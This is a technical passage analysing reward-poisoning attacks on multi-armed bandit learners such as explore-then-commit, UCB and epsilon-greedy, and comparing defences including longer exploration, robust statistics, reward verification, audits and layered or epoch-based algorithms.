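In simulations of 100,000 rounds with two arms, ACE altered rewards by slightly more in total than Jun and colleagues' attack on epsilon-greedy, and by much more than their attack on UCB. UCB keeps returning to an arm that looks only moderately worse. If an attacker lowered every reward of the better arm by 1 in the running example, so that it appeared 0.5 worse instead of 0.5 better, UCB would still pull it about 236 times, and the alterations would total about 236 units. A single large alteration at the start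 avoids almost all of those pulls.

ACE also alters the feedback more than necessary against explore-then-commit. With δ = 0.05, it would alter the feedback by a total of about 230 units in the running example, because it allows for errors in both averages at every pull.

Liu and Shroff describe their theorem as the first evidence that no robust bandit algorithm is immune to an adaptive online attack. The theorem holds for learners with logarithmic regret that make no provision for an attack. Wang and colleagues design learners that know the corruption budget C and keep their regret of order (K/Δ) log T + KC against a strong adversary. The two results are compatible because such a learner can use C to decide how long to explore, and ACE would then run out of budget before succeeding.

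### When rewards have a floor

A reward of −9 would look obviously wrong in a log of clicks or star ratings, which have fixed limits. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover rewards with such limits, which can reverse the ranking of the learners.

In the earlier yes/no example, the arms succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, T = 10,000, and explore-then-commit pulls each arm 200 times. Changing 40 of those records produces a tie. Against UCB, the most the attacker can do to the better arm is record every pull as a failure, which keeps its average at 0. UCB still pulls that arm whenever its bonus exceeds the target's index, which settles at about 0.45. The bonus is 1.5√(log t / N), since rewards between 0 and 1 allow σ = 0.5. UCB therefore pulls the better arm about 104 times in all, and the attacker has to change about 63 successes to failures.

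The table gives the expected cost over 10,000 rounds, without an allowance for noise. The Gaussian column uses the running example.

| Learner | Growth with unlimited rewards | Gaussian rewards | Yes/no rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | log(T)/Δ, with m chosen for the gap | 52 (m = 104) | 40 (m = 200) |
| Epsilon-greedy, exploring with probability 20/t | Δ log T | 36 | 14 |
| UCB with the 3σ bonus | Δ + √log T | 9.6 | 63 |

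These figures depend on the settings. Attacking explore-then-commit takes more poisoning if m is larger, and attacking epsilon-greedy takes more if it explores more. None of the papers on these attacks simulates explore-then-commit alongside the other two learners, so the ranking is based on calculation.

An attack on UCB is even harder when the target arm almost always fails, because turning every other arm's successes into failures barely puts the target ahead. Zeng, Poon and colleagues simulated this with ten films, using a target that users rated favourably only 1.6% of the time. Whenever UCB showed another film, one of their attackers lowered its rating within the valid range. After a million rounds, UCB was still showing films other than the target nearly half the time.

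Their own attack succeeded by adding fake records before deployment, a period much like the exploration phase. When the target's mean is well above the lowest possible reward, the attack needs on the order of K log T records. Near the lowest reward, this rises to order T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3). For two arms, σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the formulas give about 190 records for a target with a mean of 0.4 and about 59,000 for one with a mean of 0. Against explore-then-commit, the expected total change to the feedback is mΔ in both cases, because only the difference between the arms matters.

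### Raising the target

A raising attack on UCB has to continue for as long as the attacker wants the learner to keep pulling the target, because genuine rewards bring the target's average back down. In the running example, the attacker would have to add about 0.5 to nearly every reward, or roughly 5,000 units in total by round 10,000. Jun and colleagues note that the total added must be proportional to T, because a successful attack makes the learner pull the target in almost every round.

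A single large increase doesn't keep UCB away from the better arm for long. Suppose the attacker added 52 units to the target's first reward. After 13 pulls, the target's average would be down to about 4, while the other arm's bonus would be almost 5. UCB would then pull the better arm again in about round 15. The same 52 units would reverse explore-then-commit's choice for the whole horizon.

### How soon genuine rewards correct the mistake

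UCB does return to every arm eventually, but it can take a very long time. If an arm has N pulls and its average is d below the target's, its bonus catches up at about round

t = exp(Nd²/(9σ²))

Zeng, He and colleagues prove a version of this with an added margin for noise and call it exponential suppression. Because the time grows exponentially, a slightly larger alteration keeps UCB away from the better arm for much longer. In the running example, an alteration of 9.6 units keeps it away for about 10,000 rounds, and one of 12.5 units for about 10 million.

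Once UCB returns to the better arm, it recovers quickly. After one more genuine reward, that arm's average rises from about −9.1 to −4.3, while its bonus is still about 6.5. UCB therefore keeps pulling it, and each further reward improves the average. Over a horizon of 100,000 rounds, UCB would incur about 6,000 units of regret from the 9.6-unit attack before recovering, whereas explore-then-commit would incur 49,860 if its commitment were reversed. However, an attacker that knew about the longer horizon could keep UCB on the wrong arm throughout with an attack of about 10.7 units.

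Epsilon-greedy recovers differently, through random exploration. Suppose it explores with probability 20/t, and the attacker stops after round 10,000, having kept the better arm's estimated reward just below the other arm's. The learner still explores the better arm about once every 1,000 rounds, now with unpoisoned feedback, and one or two of these pulls may be enough to raise that arm's estimate above the other's.

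The attacker's task is also simpler against explore-then-commit. With m = 104, the attacker can stop at round 208. Against UCB or epsilon-greedy, an attacker who maintains a condition on the averages has to monitor the learner for the whole horizon and calculate a new alteration after each relevant pull. The one-off attack on UCB avoids this but depends on knowing the bonus. If the learner used 4.5√(log t / N), an alteration designed for the smaller bonus would keep it away from the better arm for only about 135 rounds.

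### Planted rewards in a game

Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, study a raising attack on UCB that falsifies no records. A leader and a learner play a repeated game in which the learner's reward depends on both players' actions. The leader first plays so that one of the learner's actions earns high rewards, then switches to play that benefits itself. The learner keeps choosing the same action because that action's average reward is still favourable.

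In the main example, the action at first gives the learner a reward of 1 and the alternative gives 0. After the switch, the rewards are 0.45 and 0.55. The leader supplied 1,000 good rewards and switched in round 1,002, and the learner didn't leave until round 4,528. This learner explored very little, with a bonus of 0.2√(log t / N). In other games, learners with a bonus ten times as large left after two rounds. A learner that checked for a sudden drop in reward left after three.

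The paper's theorem assumes that the leader knows both players' payoffs and can see the learner's averages and pull counts. The claim that the leader's gain grows in proportion to T also depends on the learner staying trapped for a number of rounds proportional to T. Kocabay and colleagues don't derive this condition from UCB's rule. It can't hold for arbitrarily long horizons if the learner has tried the alternatives only a limited number of times, because a neglected action's bonus grows without limit while the favoured action's average can never exceed 1.

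The simulation does not support the paper's main claim either, that deception earns the leader more than the best fixed strategy would against a learner that responded perfectly. With the example's payoffs, that fixed strategy would earn 10/11 per round, or about 181,800 over the 200,000 rounds. The deceptive leader earned about 150,200. It did earn more than a leader that used the fixed strategy against the same UCB learner, which earned about 95,000 because the learner often chose the other action.

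The trap would last as long as the theorem requires against an explore-then-commit learner. The leader would have to give the chosen action high rewards for only its m exploration pulls, and the learner would then play it for the remaining T − mK rounds.

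## Protecting the exploration data

An explore-then-commit learner ignores rewards after round mK, so it only has to protect its exploration rewards. It can collect enough of them to outweigh the false rewards that the adversary's budget allows, compare the arms by a statistic that is less sensitive to false rewards than an average, or check the rewards against their source before using them.

### Exploring for longer

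Suppose that there are two arms and that the learner knows the corruption budget C. Changing a recorded reward by one unit changes the difference between the two averages by 1/m, so the whole budget can change it by at most C/m. Chance has to supply the rest of a reversal. Write D, as before, for the chance error in the inferior arm's average minus the chance error in the better arm's. A wrong commitment now requires D ≥ Δ − C/m instead of D ≥ Δ, which gives

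P(wrong commitment) ≤ exp(−m(Δ − C/m)²/4)

as long as mΔ > C. The bound covers strong adversaries as well as weak ones, because it limits what the alterations can achieve without assuming anything about how the adversary chose them.

In the running example (two arms, Gaussian noise of variance 1, a gap of 0.5 and T = 10,000), a budget of 52 cancels the whole gap when m = 104. The learner is then as likely to choose the wrong arm as the right one. With m = 275, the same budget shifts the difference between the sample means by at most 0.19, and the error bound is 0.0013, close to the 0.0015 that m = 104 gives without an adversary. The larger m raises exploration regret from 52 to about 138.

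The learner incurs these 86 extra units of regret in every run, even without an attack. An adversary that uses 52 units of corruption against m = 104 succeeds half the time, so it adds about 2,450 units of regret on average. The longer exploration therefore reduces expected regret if the chance of such an attack is above about 3.5%.

For an error bound of δ,

m = (4/Δ²) log(1/δ) + 2C/Δ

is always enough. The first term is the number of pulls the learner would need without an adversary. Each of the additional 2C/Δ pulls of the inferior arm loses Δ, so protection against a budget of C adds at most 2C to the exploration regret, however small the gap is.

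A large attack budget still forces the learner to explore for much of the horizon. To keep the error bound at 0.0015 in the running example, the learner needs about 660 pulls of each arm against a budget of 200. Against a budget of 1,000, it needs about 2,500 pulls of each arm, which together take up half of the 10,000 rounds. If the budget exceeds about 2,140, even exploring in every round would not be enough.

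An adversary may also respond to the longer exploration by increasing its budget, if it can. With m = 275, it expects to need 138 units, and each unit still causes about 34 units of regret.

Longer exploration doesn't help if the adversary can alter a fixed share of the records, because its budget then grows in proportion to m. In the yes/no example with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, altering just over 10% of the records reverses the expected result for every m.

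### When the gap or the budget is unknown

A learner that overestimates the gap may choose too small an m. If the true gap is 0.25 instead of 0.5, an adversary with 52 units makes a learner using m = 275 commit to the wrong arm about 24% of the time.

A data-dependent stopping time avoids this problem if it accounts for the adversary's budget, C. Garivier and colleagues' rule for an unknown gap ends exploration once the arms' average rewards differ by more than a threshold that depends on n, the number of pairs pulled so far. An adversary can defeat the unmodified rule by altering the first pair of rewards by a total of about 6 units. If the learner adds C/n to the threshold, it can commit to the wrong arm only if the averages of the genuine rewards would have differed by more than the original threshold in that arm's favour.

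For C = 52, if the genuine averages equal the true means and nobody attacks, the learner stops after about 207 pairs instead of 69. If the adversary uses its whole budget to narrow the observed gap, the learner stops after about 328. Exploration regret is about 104 in the first case and 164 in the second, so not knowing the gap adds little regret compared with choosing m = 275 with the gap known.

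Wang and colleagues analyse a similar rule for any number of arms and a strong adversary. The learner pulls the surviving arms in rotation and drops an arm once its average trails the leader's by more than

2(√(log(2KT/δ)/n) + C/n)

where n is the number of pulls each surviving arm has had. With two arms, this is explore-then-commit with a data-dependent stopping time. This rule gives the regret of order (K/Δ) log T + KC mentioned earlier. Lykouris and colleagues, who proposed the rule, had proved a bound in which the budget's contribution was C/Δᵢ for each arm. The improvement comes from showing that an arm needs only about C/Δᵢ extra pulls, each of which loses Δᵢ.

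The constants are large. According to the proof, 64 log(2KT/δ)/Δ² + 8C/Δ pulls are enough to eliminate an arm. (The lemma gives 36 and 6 instead of 64 and 8, which the proof does not support.) In the yes/no example, with δ = K/T, the first term alone is about 30,600 pulls, three times the horizon. The rule itself would stop much sooner. If it allowed for 40 altered records and there was no attack, it would drop the worse arm after about 2,650 pulls of each arm, losing 530 successes. That is still 13 times the m = 200 pulls used earlier.

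No algorithm can avoid the KC term against a strong adversary. In Wang and colleagues' proof, one arm always gives a small reward ε, the others always give 0, and the adversary changes every ε to 0 until its budget runs out, so the good arm looks no better than the others for its first C/ε pulls. Pulling even half of the arms that many times takes KC/(2ε) rounds, nearly all of which lose ε, so regret reaches about KC/2. Against a weak adversary, a learner that pulls arms at random can reduce the extra regret to order C.

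These guarantees hold only if the assumed budget is at least as large as the real one. An adversary with a larger budget than the learner assumed may cause regret proportional to T. Wang and colleagues call this difference a "robust-or-not" separation.

When the adversary's budget is unknown, the proposed algorithm works in phases, each twice as long as the last. Early phases assume a large budget and so eliminate few arms, and later phases assume progressively smaller budgets. A late phase may underestimate the real budget and drop the best arm, but by then each surviving arm has been pulled so many times that the adversary can only make the learner replace the best arm with one almost as good. The regret is of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithmic factors.

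Another version runs about log₂ T copies of the elimination algorithm, each assuming a different budget, while a master algorithm learns which copy performs best. This version's regret is of order KC√T or √(KC) T^(2/3), depending on the master algorithm.

None of these bounds is informative in the running example. With K = 2 and C = 52, KC² is 5,408, more than the 5,000 units the learner would lose by pulling the wrong arm in every round. KC√T is 10,400, and √(KC) T^(2/3) is about 4,700 before constants and logarithmic factors. The paper has no simulations to show how the algorithms perform at such horizons.

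The square in C² follows from a more general result. If an algorithm has regret R without an attack, an adversary with a budget of order R can make its regret proportional to T. An algorithm with regret of order √T is therefore vulnerable to a budget of order √T, and a bound of the form √T + C^β can hold only if β is at least 2. A learner that does not know the budget cannot have both very low regret without an attack and strong protection against one.

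### Medians and trimmed means

If rewards have no upper or lower limit, one false record can reverse a comparison of averages. The median, the middle value once the rewards are sorted, does not depend on how extreme the largest and smallest rewards are.

In the running example, about 72 of the better arm's 104 rewards lie above the worse arm's median. To reverse the comparison of medians, the adversary has to push about 20 of these below that level, leaving 52. If it can't choose which records it alters, some of them will already be below that median, so it has to alter about 29.

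But each change can be small. The adversary can lower the 20 rewards of the better arm that lie between the two medians to just below the worse arm's median, a total change of about 5 units. If it also raises rewards of the worse arm so that the medians meet halfway, it changes about ten rewards of each arm by an average of 0.13, a total of about 2.6 units.

The median depends only on which rewards lie above and below the middle, so an attacker can shift it by slightly changing the rewards close to the middle. For Gaussian rewards with variance 1 and a small gap Δ, the smallest successful attack on the median has a total magnitude of about mΔ²/10, compared with mΔ for the average.

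A trimmed mean is a compromise in which the learner discards the same share of each arm's highest and lowest rewards and averages the rest. The table compares the three statistics for m = 104, with a trimmed mean that discards five rewards at each end. The last column gives the number of pulls per arm at which each statistic's chance errors would be as small as those of an average of 104 rewards.

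| Statistic | Fewest altered records | Smallest total magnitude | Pulls for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 52 | 104 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 47 | 107 |
| Median | 20 | 2.6 | 164 |

The best statistic depends on what limits the adversary, because the attack that alters the fewest records is not the one that makes the smallest total change. The median gives the most protection if the adversary has to set up a false account for every record. It gives the least against an intruder who can edit the whole log but fears that someone will notice large changes. The trimmed mean loses almost no precision and keeps most of the average's resistance to small changes, but it fails once the adversary alters more records than the learner discards.

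Robust statistics help less when rewards fall in a narrow range. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing one record moves an average of m rewards by at most 1/m. Even without robust statistics, an attacker must therefore change at least mΔ records to reverse the order of two averages that differ by Δ.

For yes/no rewards, the median is always 0 or 1, apart from exact ties. In the website test where 3% of one group and 2.5% of the other bought something, both medians are 0, and would still be 0 if one button led to ten times as many purchases as the other. A trimmed mean that discards the top and bottom 5% of rewards would also be 0 for both groups, because it would discard every purchase.

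### Guarantees when a share of the records is false

*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) studies a learner that compares medians. An adversary replaces each reward with probability ε and can choose any replacement value, so its budget limits the share of records it corrupts, not the total size of the changes. The paper gives the example of a student who surveys academics to find out which department pays best, while some respondents misread the question or convert currencies wrongly. If salaries range up to $1 million, false answers from 10% of respondents can move an average by roughly $100,000, but they move the median much less if most salaries are close to it.

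Their simplest algorithm pulls every arm equally often and chooses the one with the highest median, so it is the exploration phase of explore-then-commit with medians in place of averages. They consider three adversaries:

- An oblivious adversary fixes the distributions of its false rewards in advance.
- A prescient adversary sees every genuine reward, past and future, and knows which records chance will let it replace, before it chooses the false values.
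- A malicious adversary can also influence which records it replaces, depending on their values, as long as it replaces a share ε on average.

More pulls cannot remove the error these adversaries cause. Suppose that the recorded rewards are spread evenly between −1.11 and 1.11 and the learner knows that 10% of them may be false. The genuine rewards could lie evenly between −1 and 1, with false ones added at both ends, or between −0.89 and 1.11, with all the false ones at the bottom. The true median is 0 in the first case and 0.11 in the second, but the recorded rewards have the same distribution in both, so the learner cannot tell the cases apart however much data it collects.

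In general, an oblivious or prescient adversary can move an arm's recorded median by up to ε/(2(1−ε)) of the distribution, and a malicious one by up to ε. With ε = 10%, an oblivious or prescient adversary can move the recorded median anywhere between about the 44th and 56th percentiles of the genuine rewards, and a malicious one anywhere between the 40th and 60th. For one arm in the running example, the two formulas give the same thresholds of 29 and 20 records.

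Altschuler and colleagues subtract these unavoidable errors from the difference between the arms' medians and call the result the effective gap. The number of pulls a learner needs grows as one over the square of the effective gap, just as it grows as one over Δ² without false records. They prove that no algorithm can do much better. If 5% of each arm's records are false in the running example, the effective gap is 0.37 against an oblivious or prescient adversary and 0.25 against a malicious one. The learner then needs about 1.8 times as many pulls as it would without false records, or 4 times as many if the adversary is malicious. Once the share of false records reaches about 16%, or 10% for a malicious adversary, the effective gap is zero, and the medians no longer identify the better arm however long the learner explores.

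Some algorithms that eliminate arms in stages do not work when feedback is contaminated. These algorithms may drop the best arm as long as a nearly equal one survives, because the small losses normally add up to a small total. Under contamination, each such replacement adds another unavoidable error. A learner that compares all the arms at once, as explore-then-commit does, makes this error only once.

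The learner needs an upper bound on ε, which is as hard to determine as C. It also needs bounds on how widely the rewards spread and how sparse they are near the median. Altschuler and colleagues concede that these last two would be hard or even impossible to estimate in practice.

Choosing the arm with the highest median can also give the wrong answer when nobody has altered the data. An arm that usually gives a small reward but occasionally a large one may have the highest mean and a low median, and regret depends on the mean. In *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021) therefore estimate the mean itself, using a trimmed mean that discards a share ε/2 of the rewards at each end. They point out that Altschuler and colleagues' assumptions exclude all discrete rewards, including yes/no ones.

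The unavoidable error of the trimmed mean is of order σε√log(1/ε), where σ measures the noise. No estimator can improve on this order for the broad class of rewards considered. The guarantee covers only an oblivious adversary and requires at least (8/ε²) log(1/δ) pulls of each arm before the learner may rely on the trimmed mean. For ε = 10% and δ = 0.0015, that is about 5,200 pulls per arm, so two arms would need more than the 10,000 rounds of the running example.

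Mukherjee and colleagues simulated four arms whose Gaussian rewards had means of 2.5, 2.3, 2 and 0.6, with 10% of the records false. With the same elimination method, medians needed slightly fewer pulls than trimmed means, as the theory predicts for Gaussian rewards. Their other algorithm, which concentrates its pulls on the leader and its closest rival, did best here and on two real datasets, one of ratings from the *New Yorker* caption contest and one of drug compounds. But it used narrower confidence intervals than those in their theorem, and with the theorem's intervals the elimination method did better, so the comparison is weak evidence about which statistic is preferable.

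### Verified rewards

A learner that can verify some rewards doesn't have to guess how much the adversary has altered. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, the learner can check exactly what the arm produced on any pull, either through a channel the adversary cannot reach or through an audit. Verification takes money or effort, so the learner tries to verify as few rewards as possible.

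Explore-then-commit suits this defence. The paper's modified version, Secure-ETC, verifies every reward during exploration and none afterwards. It explores until it identifies the best arm with an error probability of at most 1/T, then commits to that arm. Whatever the adversary's budget, the expected number of verifications is of order Σᵢ log(T)/Δᵢ² and the regret is of order Σᵢ log(T)/Δᵢ.

A number of pulls fixed in advance cannot guarantee logarithmic regret when the gap is unknown, so the paper rules it out. If the learner in the running example knows the gap, it can verify the 208 rewards of its usual exploration phase, about 2% of all rounds, and its regret is again at most about 59. If it doesn't know the gap, Garivier and colleagues' stopping rule would need about 138 verified rewards when the averages match the true means. The adversary cannot cut exploration short, because the rule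 uses only genuine rewards. However, Secure-ETC has a small chance of exploring, and verifying rewards, until the horizon.

No algorithm can keep its regret logarithmic with far fewer verifications. In the proof, the adversary replaces every unverified reward with 0. These zeros contain no information about the arms, so all the evidence has to come from verified rewards, and reliably distinguishing the best arm takes about log T units of evidence.

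If each verification counts as one unit of regret, verification can add more regret than it prevents when the gap may be very small. In the worst case, the total regret, including verification, is at least of order T^(2/3). The reason is the same as in Chen and Al Kontar's testing problem, where a decision-maker learns only from tests that add to its loss.

The paper also considers a learner limited to B verifications. If the adversary has an unlimited budget, the learner's worst-case regret is at least of order T√(K/B), because the learner cannot detect a gap much smaller than √(K/B) from B genuine rewards.

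If the adversary's budget is also limited, the learner can use a few verified rewards to limit the influence of the unverified ones. The paper's algorithm for this case, Secure-BARBAR, verifies the first B/K pulls of each arm. If a later average differs from the verified one by more than a permitted margin, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest value within that margin. Against a weak adversary, the corruption adds regret of order C or T/√B, whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of arms. A similar approach works against a strong adversary if the learner knows C, but the paper leaves open the case where C is unknown.

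Protecting a learner that keeps exploring takes far more verification, at least with the method in the same paper. Secure-UCB verifies an arm's rewards until it has verified 1,200 log(T)/Δ̂² of them, where Δ̂ is a cautious estimate of the smallest gap. In the yes/no example this would be at least 276,000 rewards per arm, so the learner would verify the reward in all 10,000 rounds. The theorem for Secure-UCB applies to this example only if the horizon is longer than about 700,000 rounds.

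A learner can also use verification just to find out whether anyone has altered the log. Suppose an adversary changed 41 of the 400 exploration records in the yes/no example. If the learner verifies 27 records chosen at random before it commits, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record, and it can then verify the rest. In the website test, where 51 altered records out of 20,000 are enough, the same chance of detection requires about 1,140 checks. Spot checks therefore require more records when the gap is small, because the adversary needs to alter a smaller fraction of the log.

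Verification works only if a genuine reward exists somewhere and the learner can retrieve it. It would catch an intruder who changes the news site's log after a visit, but not the design agency that pays visitors, because those visitors really did what the log records. Fake accounts on a restaurant app are a similar problem. Confirming that an account gave five stars does not show that its owner ate there, so the app would have to check a booking or a payment instead.

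The person who verifies the rewards must also be independent of the adversary, as the valsartan trials illustrate.

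## Checking and reversing the commitment

A learner could detect some kinds of poisoning without extra pulls by using the rewards it receives after committing. To detect other kinds, it would have to pull a rejected arm again.

### Watching the chosen arm

Suppose that in the running example (two arms, Gaussian noise of variance 1, a gap of 0.5, T = 10,000 and m = 104) a raising attack has made the learner commit to the inferior arm by lifting that arm's exploration average by about 0.5. The adversary stops at round 208, and the arm's expected reward returns to its true mean, about 0.5 below its exploration average. After 100 further pulls, the difference between the arm's exploration and later averages has a standard error of √(1/104 + 1/100) = 0.14, so the drop is about 3.6 standard errors.

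If the learner explores again whenever the drop exceeds three standard errors, a check after 100 pulls detects this attack about 72% of the time. By then, the learner has lost only 50 units by pulling the wrong arm. Checking after 1,000 pulls instead raises the detection rate to about 97%, but also raises the loss to 500 units. Without an attack, a single check has roughly a 1 in 740 chance of a false alarm.

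The chosen arm's average reward tends to fall slightly after exploration even when nobody has altered the feedback, because chance has usually raised the highest of several averages. This hardly matters with two arms and a clear gap between them. But with ten equally good arms and m = 104, the winner's exploration average is expected to be 0.15 above its true mean, so the learner needs a higher threshold. A drop also doesn't show what caused it. The environment may have changed since exploration, though that also gives the learner reason to explore again.

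To hide the attack completely, the adversary would have to add 0.5 to every later reward. That totals 4,896 units over the rest of the horizon, as much as the regret the attack causes. Letting part of the drop show would reduce the total, but keeping the drop right at the alarm threshold until the last round would still take about 2,000 units.

### Audit pulls of the rejected arm

The learner cannot detect a lowering attack from the chosen arm's rewards, because the false records belong to the better arm, which it no longer pulls. The chosen arm keeps giving rewards like those it gave during exploration. With two arms, lowering takes no more alteration than raising, so an adversary that expects the learner to watch for a drop will lower the better arm's rewards instead. With more arms, watching the chosen arm helps by making the attack larger. In the earlier five-arm example, it pushes the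 adversary from a raising attack of 40 units to a lowering attack of 100. If the adversary can raise the target's average by 0.1 without setting off the alarm, a mixture of raising and lowering takes 70 units.

Only new pulls of the rejected arm, or audit pulls, can expose a lowering attack. If the commitment was right, each audit pull loses Δ, so s of them cost the learner sΔ. To conceal a lowering attack, the adversary has to lower the audit rewards too, which adds sΔ to its bill. In the running example, an audit of 104 pulls costs 52 units on each side. (Half as many pulls would be enough to guard against chance. A learner that has pulled the chosen arm thousands of times knows its mean almost exactly, so only the audited arm's average is noisy.)

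Longer exploration offers the same one-for-one exchange. An audit has the advantage of coming later, when the adversary may have lost access to the log. If the audit compares only new rewards, it restores the better arm no matter how much the adversary altered during exploration. The loss before the correction is 396 units if the audit starts in round 1,000 and 2,396 if it starts in round 5,000, compared with 4,896 if the learner never corrects the mistake.

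But an audit that can overturn a wrong commitment can also overturn a right one. An adversary can leave the exploration rewards unchanged and alter the audit rewards by a total of 52 units instead. This attack causes about 86 units of regret per unit of alteration if the audit starts in round 1,000 and 47 if it starts in round 5,000, compared with 94 for the original attack on exploration. An early audit is therefore better if the adversary stops altering rewards after exploration, while a late one is better if it continues. Combining the audit rewards with the exploration rewards would raise the alteration needed for an attack to 104 units, but the adversary could do all of it during exploration and then stop.

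Random timing means a weak adversary needs more corruption to fool an audit. Suppose the learner scatters the 104 audit pulls at random over 2,000 rounds. A strong adversary still needs only 52 units of corruption, but a weak one has to shift rewards by half the gap in every round, as it does against random exploration pulls. That totals 500 units, measured by the per-round maximum.

### A slower learner that can overrule a faster one

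Arm elimination also makes irrevocable decisions, and can make them on even less data. Lykouris and colleagues show that corrupting on the order of log T early rounds can be enough to make it drop the best arm. In the earlier yes/no example (success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, T = 10,000), an adversary could make the better arm always fail and the worse arm always succeed. After only 77 pulls of each arm, the learner's usual margin for chance would be small enough for it to eliminate the better arm.

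Wider confidence intervals prevent this when the learner knows C, but they add regret in every run, attacked or not. To avoid that, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of the elimination algorithm, a fast one with ordinary intervals and a slow one. In each round the slow copy chooses the arm with probability 1/C, and otherwise the fast copy does. Each copy learns only from its own pulls.

The adversary can't predict which copy will run, so on average at most one unit of its budget reaches the slow copy. With probability at least 1 − δ, that amount is at most log(1/δ) + 3, whatever C is. The slow copy therefore needs only slightly wider intervals, and its decisions override those of the fast copy.

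Suppose poisoning has made the fast copy eliminate the better of two arms. The learner then pulls the worse arm in nearly every round until the slow copy has enough evidence to eliminate it. The fast copy must then drop that arm too, which leaves it with none, so the learner switches to the arm that remains in the slow copy. In the yes/no example with C = 40, this correction would take more than 200,000 rounds, because the slow copy runs in one round out of 40 and needs about 2,800 pulls of each arm.

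For an unknown budget, Lykouris and colleagues run about log₂ T copies, or layers. Layer 2 runs in a quarter of the rounds, layer 3 in an eighth, and so on, and layer 1 runs in the rest. Any layer that runs no more often than one round in C receives about one unit of corruption or less on average. An elimination in one layer applies to all the faster layers, so the learner follows the quick but unreliable layers until a slower one corrects them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most a constant times

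Σᵢ (KC log(KT/δ) + log T) · log(KT/δ) / Δᵢ

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. This bound assumes a weak adversary. One that could see which layer was running would save its budget for the slow layers.

Even a weak adversary can force regret of order C on any learner, because the learner can only guess while the adversary makes two arms look identical. Lykouris and colleagues also prove a lower bound for learners whose regret without an attack is only of order log T. Such a learner rarely pulls an arm that looks inferior, so it goes through long stretches with only a few pulls of that arm. If an adversary makes the best arm look inferior before such a stretch, the learner gets almost no genuine evidence of the error until the stretch ends. The attack in this proof alters only the best arm's rewards, so monitoring the chosen arm would not reveal it.

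### Keeping every arm in play

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, take a simpler approach, in which the learner never eliminates an arm permanently. Their algorithm is called BARBAR, for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It works in epochs that become longer over time:

1. At the start of an epoch, take each arm's estimated gap from the previous epoch. In the first epoch, use 1 for every arm.
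2. Plan λ/(estimated gap)² pulls of each arm, where λ is a constant, and draw the arms at random in these proportions.
3. At the end, estimate the gaps again from this epoch's rewards alone. No estimate may fall below 1/2 after the first epoch, 1/4 after the second, and so on.

An arm that looks bad gets fewer pulls, but always at least λ in expectation. Poisoned rewards affect the next epoch's schedule and then drop out of the averages. They still have some indirect influence, because the schedule affects the precision of the next estimates, but in the proof this influence shrinks by a factor of eight with each epoch.

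Suppose λ = 100 in the yes/no example, and ignore chance. The first two epochs last 200 and 800 rounds, and the adversary turns all of the better arm's successes into failures. In the third epoch, the learner plans 735 pulls of the better arm and 1,600 of the worse one. If the adversary now stops, the 735 uncorrupted rewards give the better arm the higher estimate again, and it gets two-thirds of the pulls in the fourth epoch. A weak adversary needs about 600 units of corruption, measured by the per-round maximum, to corrupt the first two epochs. Reversing explore-then-commit with m = 200 takes about 40 units if the order of pulls is fixed.

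A λ of 100 is much too small for the published guarantee, which is proved for λ = 1,024 log((8K/δ) log₂ T). With that λ and δ = 0.05, the first epoch alone would last about 17,000 rounds, so BARBAR would choose between the two arms at random for all of a 10,000-round test.

The regret of BARBAR is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

KC + Σᵢ (log T/Δᵢ) · log((K/δ) log T)

The budget now adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. In the yes/no example with C = 40 and δ = 0.05, this expression is about 350, while the layered algorithm's is about 67,000. Neither number includes the constant factor, and the learner could lose at most 2,000 in that example, so the numbers are useful only for comparing how the two bounds depend on C. Gupta and colleagues also assume a weak adversary.

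### Committing only after repeated checks

Two 2026 papers on pricing keep the idea of a commitment but make the learner test it first. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026), a seller posts a price between 0 and 1 in each round. Every buyer values the product at the same unknown amount and buys if the price is no higher than that. The seller sees only whether a sale took place, and an adversary can falsify this feedback in at most C rounds.

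Without an adversary, the seller could find the valuation by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, but one false answer would permanently send this search into the wrong half. The robust version therefore tests both ends of the current interval before each halving, expecting a sale only at the lower end. If either answer is wrong, the seller goes back to the previous, larger interval. A step with truthful answers always brings the search one step closer to the right final interval, and a corrupted step takes it at most one step further away, so C false answers delay the search by at most a number of steps proportional to C.

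Once the interval's length is at most 1/T, the seller keeps testing it by offering its two ends as prices. If C is known, the seller commits to the lower end after the interval has passed C + 1 tests, counting passes from before the search left the interval and after it returned. This is enough because a wrong interval fails every test in which the adversary falsifies no answers. If the valuation is below the interval, the lower price produces no sale, and if it is above, the upper price produces a sale. The adversary can falsify at most C answers, so a wrong interval can pass at most C tests.

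The regret is of order C + log T. For T = 10,000 and C = 40, the constants in Kalupahana and colleagues' proof limit the regret to about 830, compared with revenue of up to 10,000.

The rule of C + 1 tests assumes noiseless feedback, where one contradiction proves that either the interval or the answer is wrong. In a noisy bandit, each test must be a batch of pulls. Faking a batch of s audit pulls takes about sΔ units of corruption, so a learner that knows C must make more than C/Δ audit pulls in total before it can stop testing. This is of the same order as the extra exploration that protects ordinary explore-then-commit.

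If C is unknown, the seller can never safely stop testing the upper end, however many tests have passed, because the adversary may be able to falsify one more answer. The seller therefore keeps testing, but less and less often. After s two-round blocks on the same interval, it posts the upper price with probability 4 log(T/δ)/s, or always if this exceeds 1. If the upper price produces a sale, the seller backtracks and tests that interval more often on the next visit. With T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, a seller that has found the right interval and faces no attack still loses about 275 sales to these tests. The regret is of order C + log T · log(T/δ) when the adversary must decide whether to corrupt a round before the seller draws the price.

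### Checks when each case is different

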